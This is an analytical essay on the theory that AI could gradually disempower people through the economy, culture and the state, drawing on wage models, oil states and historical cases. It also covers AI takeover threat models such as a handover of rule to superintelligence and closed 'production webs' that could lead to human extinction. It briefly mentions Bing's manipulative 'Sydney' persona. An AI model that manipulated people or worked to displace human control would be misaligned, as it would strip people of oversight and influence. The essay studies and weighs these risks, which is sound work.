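Handover makes most sense to someone like the employee Teslo met, who believes that superintelligence is coming soon and that people will lose control of it whatever they do. If both beliefs are true, it is better to choose the ruler carefully than to get one by accident. But the argument depends mostly on those beliefs, and *AI 2040* rejects at least one of them, since its plan depends on governments being able to gain another ten years.

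## Theories of how reliance on AI could turn into replacement

People could lose control of their society without choosing a machine ruler or having a machine seize power, a process Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that institutions are implicitly aligned with human interests because they depend on human participation, and that this alignment weakens as AI takes over what people do in the economy, culture and the state. Votes and purchases also lose influence, in their view. They think the process could end in an existential catastrophe even without a conspiracy of machines or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

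### The economy

In most transactions today, both the buyer and the seller are people. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and that about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Even if nobody involved cares about her, a commuter can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to be paid, and she can afford it because somebody pays for her work.

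Earlier machines left the economy dependent on human workers because each took over a narrow job. A calculator does the sums, but a person still has to know which sums to do. AI may eventually do both. Households would then get their money mainly from ownership or state support, and people with neither would have little say in what the economy produced. Firms would also let AI choose their suppliers, staff and investments, so people would make fewer of the decisions about production.

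Besides the competitive pressure in Dean Ball's example of the firm, lower costs push employers to replace people with AI. Copying a trained system takes only computing power, while an accountant takes years to train. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people, and almost nothing comparable for software. Expectations can speed up replacement before the software works. If students think AI will soon translate everything, they study something else, translators become scarce, and agencies buy the software sooner.

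### The wage ceiling

The effect on pay follows from a short argument. Let *w* be a worker's hourly wage and *c* the full cost of having AI do what that worker does in an hour. An employer who pays more than *c* could save *w* − *c* every hour by switching, and rivals who switch can undercut one who does not. So wherever AI can do the same work,

*w* ≤ *c*.

In a hypothetical example, a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and AI can do her work for $120 an hour, a cost that halves every year. It falls to $60 after one year and to $30 after two, which matches her pay. After that, the AI's cost limits what she can charge to $15 in year 3 and $7.50 in year 4, though she is as good at bookkeeping as before. No one could predict this drop from her pay during the first two years, even though the cost of replacing her had already fallen by three-quarters.

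The ceiling does not apply when AI can do only part of the job. Suppose software drafts contracts in seconds, but the law requires a qualified person to read and sign each one. Law firms can now sell far more contracts, but only if they have enough people to sign them. Better AI therefore makes these people more valuable, and as firms compete to hire them, the wage for signing could rise well above $30.

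It also fails where customers want a human being. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, gives the examples of therapists, childminders, footballers, ballerinas and priests. He expects demand for human work to last for a while for four other reasons, which he regards as temporary: firms take time to adopt machines, some know-how exists only in workers' heads, customers distrust software, and the law reserves certain jobs for people. Doctors and lawyers may become a "human veneer", passing on advice that AI has produced. The preference for human company may last longer, though customers who choose a human will have to give up a machine service that keeps improving.

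Some economists reply that comparative advantage will always leave people something worth selling. Korinek agrees that people and machines could both gain from trade, but points out that this does not determine how much each gains. Horses still have a comparative advantage over humans in some things, but the combustion engine greatly reduced their economic value.

A better objection is that *c* might stop falling. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can. He argues that a worker's wage would settle at the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to replace them, which is what that computing power could earn in its best other use. If a data centre could be working on nuclear fusion, its owner may not want to use it for bookkeeping. Fortune (2026) quotes him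 as saying that firms may leave large parts of the labour market unchanged for this reason. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), total wages in his model never fall below their pre-AGI level.

Labour's *share* of national income still tends towards zero in that model, because output grows with computing power while the number of workers does not. For the theory of disempowerment, this share matters more than the level of wages. If the bookkeeper still earns $30 in an economy a hundred times larger, she is no poorer, but almost nothing depends on her work.

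Even the claim that people's share of income will shrink is open to dispute. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that people could keep some essential jobs, and a positive share of income, if machines need enormous computing power for physical work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that the bottleneck will be checking what AI has done and accepting liability for it. Both possibilities depend on unknown future costs.

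A wage of $7.50 might also buy more than it does now if AI makes most goods cheaper. But Korinek warns that housing, energy and food could become more expensive relative to wages.

### Four paths for wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens to wages across an economy. They divide work into small tasks, which machines take over from easiest to hardest, and assume that production needs every kind of task. Their four scenarios differ mainly in how many hard tasks there are and how quickly machines become able to do them.

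| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Grows about 2 per cent a year | Rise roughly in step with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Growth reaches 18 per cent a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
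| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Grows as capital builds up | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

A collapse here means that labour earns only as much as the machinery that could replace it. This can happen while some tasks still need a human, because displaced workers crowd into those tasks until they are no longer scarce. If *K* is the supply of machinery and *L* the supply of labour, in comparable units, the turning point comes when the automated share of tasks reaches

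(*K*/*L*) / (1 + *K*/*L*).

With equal amounts of machinery and labour, wages lose their advantage once machines can do half the tasks. With ten times as much machinery as labour, this happens only once machines can do about 91 per cent of the tasks. More machinery therefore protects wages, as long as people still have to work alongside it.

What happens to wages depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment. If some tasks always remain for humans, the paper's formula, with its illustrative values, implies that wages keep growing in the long run only if machines take over less than about 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. That threshold depends on assumed rates of saving and productivity, so it can't be used to set a safe speed of automation in a real economy.

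Korinek and Suh also show that the outcome is sensitive to factors their basic model leaves out. If production needs resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even under business as usual. If AI speeds up research, wages can rise again after a collapse. A society could also reserve some work for people, such as judging or preaching, which they call "nostalgic jobs". In the 20-year scenario, a government that slowed automation from year 14 could keep wages growing, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. If it did this alone, less cautious countries would grow far richer.

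### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread, somewhat as genes do. Until now, all of them have needed people to adopt them and pass them on. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels spreads partly because the people who adopt it do well. A destructive creed can spread too, but a community that ruins itself eventually stops passing anything on. This limit is loose, and such creeds have killed millions of people without reaching it.

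AI can write songs and recommend them, and it may increasingly be the audience for them. Ideas could then spread because machines reproduce them easily, whether or not they benefit anyone. The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

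The paper acknowledges that Sydney did little harm. Sydney also spread because people found it fascinating, so it is an example of people and machines jointly keeping an idea alive, which is still some way from a culture that no longer needs people.

AI could also change culture faster than people can adapt. Companies already test different versions of a web page to see which keeps visitors longest, and AI could refine conspiracy theories or political slogans in the same way. People took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media. They may have much less time to get used to AI friends and lovers with unlimited patience.

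Human culture could lose influence without getting worse. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, though the peoples themselves remain marginal in the states where they live.

The theory is least precise about culture. A wage gives at least a rough measure of how much an employer needs someone's work, but no such measure exists for how much a culture depends on the people who carry it. People can also keep some control over a culture without being the only ones who create it, since they can still refuse to read or teach what machines produce.

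### The state and its revenue

AI could replace the officials and soldiers who can now stall or refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a government detect and stop unrest before it became dangerous, and that rivalry between states would discourage any government from holding back. The state's need for workers' taxes is easier to measure.

Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital at 20 per cent. The figures below are invented and in arbitrary units.

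| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on capital | 8 | 36 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 42 |
| Wages' share of revenue | 69% | 14% |

The government has 62 per cent more money and much less reason to worry about workers. Before the change, a general strike would have cost it 18 of its 26 units of revenue at once, and more as idle factories stopped making profits. After it, a strike would cost 6 units and leave 36, more than the government used to collect from everyone. The government also has less to gain from paying for schools, because educated workers contribute so little of its revenue.

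Raising the tax on capital would bring in more money for citizens but would make the government depend even more on the companies that paid it. Giving every citizen an equal number of shares in those companies would spread the income, and the government would formally be taxing its people again. But these shareholders could not stop production in protest, as striking workers can, because the machines would keep running.

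The calculation shows that the government no longer needs workers' taxes, but ministers might still listen to workers, who still have votes and courts and may be the ministers' own relatives. Governments also look after pensioners and disabled people who pay little tax. Oil states are the closest comparison for a whole population whose taxes the government doesn't need, though they still need human staff.

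### How one loss speeds the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state cannot be relied on to restrain the economy, nor a healthy culture to restrain both, because each can influence the others for any purpose. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to secure favourable laws and promote favourable attitudes to smoking.

A haulage company that replaces its drivers with AI could use some of the savings to lobby against a rule that every lorry must have a human on board. It could also advertise how many lives driverless lorries save, and those claims may well be accurate, which would make the rule harder to defend. The drivers' union would have less money to defend it, having lost members and their subscriptions. Once the rule was gone, other hauliers would dismiss their drivers too, leaving the union even weaker when the next rule came up.

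Attempts to repair one system can put more strain on another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they may read. More direct democracy would give citizens more control over the state, but would also give whatever was shaping their opinions more influence over it.

These examples show that harm can spread from one system to the next. But the same connections between economy, culture and state can also work in people's favour. Dismissed drivers might win an election, tax the haulage company and use the money to rebuild their union. The losses would compound only if the companies' influence grew faster than the voters' response. The paper gives reasons to fear this but does not estimate either rate.

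*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates such reinforcing loops. In the model, the decline in people's ability to govern becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments add safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions. Because the model's equations assume the loops exist, these figures illustrate the theory but are not evidence for it.

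### Why obedient AI would not be enough

Much AI safety research tries to make each system do what its user or maker intends. Suppose this research succeeded completely. In a town with ten large employers, each employer asks its AI how to cut costs, and each AI correctly advises it to replace its staff with AI. Together, the layoffs eliminate the wages that kept the town's shops open and the council solvent. No AI disobeyed anyone and no owner wanted this outcome, but any owner who kept their staff would have lost business to the other nine.

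Kulveit and colleagues argue that a civilisation can drift away from human interests even if every AI system in it follows its instructions. Some of those instructions come from ministries, armies and tobacco companies. An AI that perfectly follows a lobbyist's instructions, for example, makes the lobbyist more effective.

A well-designed AI might warn the ten owners about the combined effect and help them negotiate an agreement. This possibility makes alignment more useful than the paper's argument suggests. People have solved similar problems by passing laws that bind every competitor. But the owners would still have to accept the agreement, and someone would have to enforce it against those who could profit by breaking it. An obedient AI would also find loopholes for any owner who asked.

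### From machine firms to human deaths

The AI researcher Andrew Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell describe one way this could lead to people dying, in a 2023 paper that Kulveit and colleagues quote. In their scenario, companies automate their internal work to act faster. They then find that other fully automated companies are the quickest to deal with, and start to prefer them as suppliers and customers. Eventually these companies form a closed loop, which Critch and Russell call a "production web".

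A simple loop might contain a mine, a smelter, a robot factory and a power company. The mine sells ore to the smelter, the smelter sells metal to the factory, and the factory sells robots to the mine. The power company sells electricity to all three and buys robots from the factory. No person works in the loop or buys anything from it. The companies would lose no sales if every human customer disappeared, so they would have no commercial reason to protect people.

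Firms can supply the spending an economy needs by investing, which answers the common objection that an economy needs consumers. A closed loop of firms can grow for a long time by using its output to build more of itself. Ownership is a more serious difficulty, because human owners would presumably want to take out some profits to spend on houses and holidays. The loop therefore requires owners who reinvest nearly everything, owners who have lost control of their companies, or companies that in effect own themselves. While consumers account for 70 per cent of spending, such a loop is a long way off.

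Writing alone in 2024, Critch expected industries to automate until they could sustain an economy without humans. That economy would then kill people through pollution, exhausted resources, war or some combination of these. Machines need land and energy but not clean air or drinkable rivers. A field might earn ten times as much from a data centre as from wheat, and when enough fields change use, people without property can no longer afford bread. A farmer who owned her field could refuse to sell, but only if courts still upheld her right to do so.

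In Critch's judgement, the chance of extinction by this gradual route is about 50 per cent. He placed most of that probability on people ceding control between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. Why disempowerment would lead to death also needs explaining, because feeding everyone might take only a small part of a vastly larger economy, and a few people or machines who cared about human survival might be enough to set that part aside. Kulveit and colleagues argue more cautiously that a permanent, worldwide loss of influence could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need a lot of land and other resources to live well.

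### Owners, advisers and voters

If income moves from labour to capital, the owners of capital get richer, and at present those owners are people, who hold it directly or through pension funds and governments. They could vote out directors, sell shares and insist that companies serve human customers. On this view, a bookkeeper who relied on her wages should have bought shares.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge replies that owning capital does not preserve power when the economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues summarise his argument with the example of English landowners, who began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose a family owns 10 per cent of an economy, and its property grows by 5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 18 per cent, the rate in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario. After ten years the family is 63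 per cent richer, but its share of the economy has fallen to about 3 per cent.

However, the aristocrats lost their place to other humans, and many of them stayed comfortable. Millidge's example shows that new owners can replace old ones, but it does not show that the new owners will be machines. A family that had invested across the whole economy, including the new factories, would have kept its share of the wealth. People could do the same with AI companies if those companies sold shares to the public and did not buy up one another's shares.

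Even then, ownership would give people control only if they could use it. A shareholder who cannot follow what the company does will probably vote as its AI recommends. Her claim to the shares also depends on courts and police, so this objection is weaker if the state no longer answers to people. Broad ownership would slow disempowerment considerably, but many people own hardly anything, and if ownership were limited to a small elite, most people would be as powerless as the theory predicts.

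Voters could also use AI to defend themselves. A nurse might have an AI adviser that read every bill, explained how it affected her and warned her when a politician was misleading her. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates of this kind, along with faster and more representative democratic procedures. They also suggest taxing AI profits, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting AI ownership of assets, though they expect such limits to be stopgaps because firms and countries gain so much by evading them.

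Good advice would help with the problem of complexity, but it would not restore the nurse's bargaining power if hospitals no longer needed nurses. She would understand what was happening to her and might still be unable to stop it. The theory's biggest gap is that she would still have a vote. A majority with functioning elections can tax the machine economy at whatever rate it likes, even if nobody in that majority has a job. People would be disempowered only if elections stopped working, or if companies and AI systems shaped what voters want. The paper describes how either could happen but gives no reason to think either must.

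### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects more broadly that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. Industrial change has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were.

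Predictions can also change what they predict. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction that AI will make people powerless could instead frighten them into preventing that. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a rupture in which people react so strongly to the prospect of superhuman AI that they redirect its development before it arrives.

He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as "global and permanent", which requires all these systems to fail eventually. Their partial answer is that countries that restrain AI to protect their people may fall behind those that do not, so the strongest economies could be the ones where people have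 least influence. This assumes that restraint would slow economic growth enough to matter, and that the leading countries would not agree to accept slower growth together.

The criticism is mostly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they believe intervention is still possible, but they say far more about why resistance would fail than about how it might succeed. Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a government could crush a revolt and emerge stronger, and that some paths may end in the disempowerment that the gradual scenarios describe.

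Both sides underestimate how much timing matters. People are best able to resist while employers and governments still need them. In the tax example, a strike would cripple the government before automation but only inconvenience it afterwards. Yet people have the least reason to resist early on, when the bookkeeper still earns $30 and the new software is making her job easier. Jedlička's mechanisms would help most if fear of losing work spread well before the work disappeared.

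### Which links are argued and which assumed

The strongest link is between cheap AI and lower bargaining power. Once AI can do the same work, the wage ceiling follows almost by definition, and the tax calculation is simple arithmetic. But it is an assumption that AI will become cheaper than people at nearly everything, and Korinek and Suh's scenarios show how much depends on it.

States and companies often treat people better when they need them, which gives some support to the theory that people who lose bargaining power also lose influence. But the theory depends on the stronger claim that laws, elections, habits and sympathy would not be enough to protect people's influence without that need. Nobody has observed a society in which states and companies did not need people.

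Two further steps in the argument are mostly assumed: that people would fail to respond in time, and that they could never recover what they had lost. There are plausible mechanisms that would delay a response, but also plausible ones that would prompt it. Permanent loss would require something like a security force that needed no human members and that no later government could reform. The case for extinction also depends on an assumption about what a machine economy would do with land and air.

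A chain like this can seem more certain than it is. If each of the four links leading to permanent disempowerment has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent. Adding extinction as a fifth link with the same odds lowers the chance to about 33 per cent. With odds of 50 per cent for each link, the figures are about 6 and 3 per cent. Nobody has good grounds for choosing between these figures, and even a 3 per cent risk of extinction would be alarming.

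## What happened in the past to groups that were no longer needed

No society has ever done without human work, but some groups have stopped being useful to rulers and employers, and others never were. The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that such groups lose influence and, sooner or later, income. Some did, but others, such as pensioners, have done rather well. There have also been people who had no power at all even though a whole economy depended on their work.

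### Oil states

A government funded mainly by oil needs its people less than other governments do. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that AI that can replace human labour would put every government in that position. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think states and companies look after ordinary people mainly because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. AI resembles oil because it takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and its owners will not need a large workforce to collect the revenue.

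Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI, because an oil state still needs people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. Its oil will also run out one day, which gives it a reason to train people for other work. They argue that even if parents want human teachers, a government that earns nothing from educated citizens has no financial reason to pay for schools. As a warning sign, *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

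These incentives do not determine how a government behaves. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take the welfare away once the threat of revolt has passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could end that threat permanently.

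### Whether oil hinders democracy

Two countries are weak evidence, so political scientists have looked for a pattern across many. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to test whether a state's dependence on oil exports predicted its democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, five years later. Ross controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the state already was. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. The effect was smaller in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income per head was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

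Ross also found that exports of food and other crops, which employ far more people, did no such harm, as one would expect if governments respond to the people they need. But taxation, one of the main links in the theory of disempowerment, explained rather little of oil's effect. When Ross added the share of revenue from ordinary taxes to his model, the measured effect of oil shrank by only 17 per cent. He describes this way of testing causes as crude, so taxation could explain more. The benefit of taxation for democracy also faded within two or three years.

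Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, rejected comparisons between countries because something in a country's past may have made it both authoritarian and dependent on oil. Weak courts, for example, may fail to restrain rulers and also deter other industries. Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800, compared each country with itself over time, and found no sign that oil hindered democracy. Ross's own article reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared countries only with themselves.

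The two methods can lead to different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose, for example, that one country's oil income grows a great deal between 1960 and 2000, and its neighbour has no oil.

| | Democracy score in 1960 | Democracy score in 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with oil | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Neighbour without oil | 3 | 7 | +4 |

Comparing how much each country's score changed from 1960 to 2000 suggests that oil lowered the score by 3 points. Comparing only the scores in 2000 gives 4 points, which is too high, because the country with oil was already 1 point behind in 1960. Looking only at the country with oil suggests that oil did no harm, since its score rose.

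Haber and Menaldo examined 53 states with oil or minerals and found that democracy fell as resource income rose in just 8 of them. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined the data and objected that this half of the study left out countries without such resources. It therefore missed that the oil states were falling behind as most of the world became more democratic in those decades.

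This objection does not apply to Haber and Menaldo's larger models, which cover 163 countries, including many without oil. Andersen and Ross object instead to the period these models cover. Before 1918 no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments seized the industry in the 1970s. One estimate puts the governments' share of the profits at 50 per cent in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974. Andersen and Ross still compared each country with itself, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found no strong evidence of harm before that date and clear evidence after it. Since 1980, countries without much oil have become democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

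The timing supports the idea that oil affects democracy once rulers, rather than foreign companies, get the money. But the effect is modest. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy scores within oil producers since 1984.

Researchers still disagree about how generally oil impedes democracy. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of sedimentary basins, where oil can form, because rulers can't choose it, and found that oil does impede democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace most of the pattern to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think the smallest of these distort the comparison through survivorship bias, and after correcting for it they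 find no general resource curse. Indonesia and Mexico produced a great deal of oil and still became democracies.

Researchers agree more widely that oil helps authoritarian governments last. Ross (2015) calls the evidence for this robust, and Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, find substantial support for it, though they see no consensus on the wider claim. Established democracies seem to be much less affected. *Resource windfalls, political regimes* reports that a jump in the price of a country's main export has little or no effect on democracies. The oil evidence therefore suggests that people who lack power have trouble getting it from a government that doesn't need their taxes, but it is much weaker evidence that people who already vote would lose their say.

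### Norway and the Gulf

When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy with a competent and fairly honest civil service for decades. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* argues that this clearly sets Norway apart from other oil producers, since democrats are less likely than dictators to grab resources to strengthen their own position. Norway's oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. But the government still needs Norwegians to work, because about 70 per cent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway's success therefore shows that good institutions can handle a large income from oil, but not that they would last if people's work were no longer needed.

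The Gulf monarchies come closer to that condition and are harder to fit into the theory. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do almost all the work in private firms. They have few political rights, although they would have power if it came from being useful in production. Qatari citizens, whose labour the economy could largely do without, receive secure jobs and generous benefits. The citizens don't have much control over the government either, but their rulers are related to some of them, recruit officials and officers from among them, and would find them hard to suppress.

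Oil is also a poor model for AI in some respects. Oil states sell to foreigners who earn wages, so they still depend on human workers, but in other countries. Oil is also profitable because it is scarce. If a dozen companies sold equally good AI, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running it, and much of the gain would go to users. Governments might then have no single rich source of revenue.

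### Soldiers and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues, citing the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, think governments widened the vote when they needed soldiers, which is what one would expect if governments share power with people they need. Britain fits this pattern well. Before the First World War, about 40 per cent of British men had no vote. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war, and took it away from most conscientious objectors for five years. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and gave most men the vote in 1909. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

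The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson emphasise the fear of revolution instead. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they ask why an elite would give up power when it could make concessions. They answer that the poor can threaten a revolution only now and then, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war. The poor have little reason to trust a promise of poor relief if the elite can withdraw it once the threat passes. The vote makes the promise believable because it lets the poor defend what they have won.

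Here is a simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers. Suppose the poor can threaten revolt in one year out of ten, and the elite gives them concessions worth 10 in those years, an average of 1 a year. If a revolution would bring them the equivalent of 4 a year, these concessions will not prevent it, and the elite has to offer something lasting, such as the vote. If the poor could threaten revolt every other year, they would get an average of 5 a year, and the elite could keep the vote to itself. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain Germany, where the socialist movement was strong and Bismarck introduced social insurance decades before parliament controlled the government.

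On this account, the vote is meant to outlast the threat that won it, and so far it has. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States ended the draft in 1973, and France had phased out conscription by the early 2000s. None of them took the vote away from the men they no longer needed as soldiers. This is evidence against the idea that rights disappear as soon as the need behind them does. But these men still worked, paid taxes and could go on strike, so their governments had lost only one of several reasons to listen to them.

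Other cases never fit this pattern. Prussia and Russia conscripted men for decades without giving them a democratic government. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, without needing them as soldiers or having much reason to fear a revolt. The political scientist Adam Przeworski concludes in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) that poorer men generally forced governments to give them the vote, while parties gave it to women because they hoped to gain at elections.

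The American South is the strongest counterexample to a simple link between being needed and having power. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after the state rewrote its constitution to stop black people from voting. Plantations still depended on black workers as much as before, and under slavery they had depended on them entirely. Planters and state governments used violence and law to prevent those workers from withholding their labour.

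Being needed seems to give people power only if they can refuse to work. Human workers in an AI economy would therefore be less secure than the theory of disempowerment suggests. A few thousand technicians might remain essential to that economy and still have no influence if whoever ran it could force them to work.

### Working horses

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, warned in 1983 that human workers would become less important, as farm horses had when tractors arrived.

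| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors on farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21 million | Almost none |
| 1920 | 25 million | 250,000 |
| 1940 | 14 million | 1.6 million |
| 1960 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Cars and lorries replaced horses in towns over much the same period. Earlier machines had created more work for horses. Railways took over the long routes in the nineteenth century, but goods still had to get to and from the station, so the number of horses grew. A prediction that horses would always find new work would have held for about eighty years, until motor vehicles took over the short trips too.

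The economic historian Gregory Clark explains in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) why the decline went so far. There was always some price at which a horse's work could compete with an engine's, but eventually that price no longer covered the horse's feed. Farmers then had no reason to breed replacements. Land that had grown oats for horses could grow food for people or for animals that people ate. A human worker would face the same problem if the wage ceiling fell below the cost of living and no other income made up the difference.

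One objection to the comparison with horses is that people can vote, own property and organise strikes. They can also buy shares in the companies whose machines replace them, or tax those companies. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study the economics of technology, add in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that people, unlike horses, can choose to prevent their own economic irrelevance.

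This reply is correct that people start with effective votes and property. The dispute is over whether they would still have them after their work had lost its value. The history of horses shows what happens to creatures with no power of their own when their work is no longer worth the cost of keeping them, but not whether people would become powerless too.

Horse numbers later recovered. The American Horse Council, an industry group, counted about 9 million in the United States in 2005. The older figures cover only farms, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the increase is clear. People kept this many horses for riding, racing and company, though humans decided how many there would be, which ones bred and what they were for.

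### Pensioners and people who cannot work

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep an income without being useful to employers. Rich countries spend about 8 per cent of their national income on public pensions. Pensioners also keep their votes and use them. According to the Census Bureau, 76 per cent of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 election, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24.

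Pensioners could not collect much, however, if workers refused to pay. The law partly protects them, and many workers think that people who have paid in all their lives deserve something back. Workers also have a stake in pensions, because without them they would have to support their own parents, and because they expect to grow old themselves. A forty-year-old bookkeeper who votes to cut pensions is also voting to cut her own. An AI system that held power would not have that last reason to protect pensioners, since it would never become an elderly human.

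It is hard to tell how much of this protection comes from law and sympathy alone. A pensioner without children gets the same pension as one with four, so nobody needs a working relative to qualify. But millions of voters with elderly parents support this rule.

Foreign aid is a rough comparison with pensions. Poor people abroad often need help more than pensioners do, but they cannot vote in the donor country, few of its voters are related to them, and hardly any expect to share their situation. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about a third of one per cent of their national income in aid. Rich countries spend roughly 24 times that share on pensions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because foreigners have paid no contributions and people feel less responsible for them. Still, it suggests that countries spend much less on people out of sympathy alone than when those people also have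 votes and relatives among the voters.

Protection also varies with political support within a single country. In 1996 the United States ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families with children but left old-age pensions in place. Single mothers could vote, but fewer of them did than pensioners, and most other voters did not expect to need the same help.

The worst case is Nazi Germany, which began murdering disabled people in institutions in 1939. Institutions had to report what work each patient could do, and the regime's propaganda presented the patients as a waste of money. Staff had gassed about 70,000 people by August 1941, when Hitler ordered the gassings to stop. By then, relatives had been asking questions, and Clemens von Galen, the Bishop of Münster, had condemned the killings from the pulpit. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, wounded soldiers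 and everyone who grew old were also in danger.

Galen appealed to people the regime needed in wartime and gave them a reason to identify with the victims. Historians disagree about how much such protests contributed to the halt, and staff went on killing patients afterwards by starvation and drugs. Neither the law nor their families could save most of the patients, even though the dictatorship that killed them still depended on human soldiers and workers.

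Disabled people have also won rights by their own efforts. In 1977 American activists occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed anti-discrimination rules it had delayed for years. They did not have to prove that the economy needed them, but they did rely on publicity, on allies who brought them food, and on officials who answered to voters, most of whom worked or had worked.

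### What the cases have in common

In these cases, people who already had votes, organisations and courts when their usefulness declined tended to keep much of what they had. Former conscripts and pensioners did, and so did Norwegians when oil made their taxes less important. People who had little power beforehand, such as the subjects of most oil-rich autocrats, found it hard to gain any. The cases do not support a rule that people have power exactly as long as others need their work, since Black workers in Louisiana lost the vote while they were essential, and pensioners keep it although most are not. These are a few well-known examples, not chosen at random, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

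This pattern is fairly hopeful for people in democracies, but it has two possible explanations. Rights may last because established institutions and habits keep themselves going. Or they may last because the people who hold them can still rely on others whom the government needs. Pensioners, for example, have working children, former conscripts have jobs, and even oil money comes from the wages of customers abroad. Both explanations predict the same result in every case so far, because people have always grown the food, collected the taxes and carried the guns. They would predict different results only in a society where AI did all of that and everyone lost their usefulness at once.

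## Experiments and usage records on people giving way to AI

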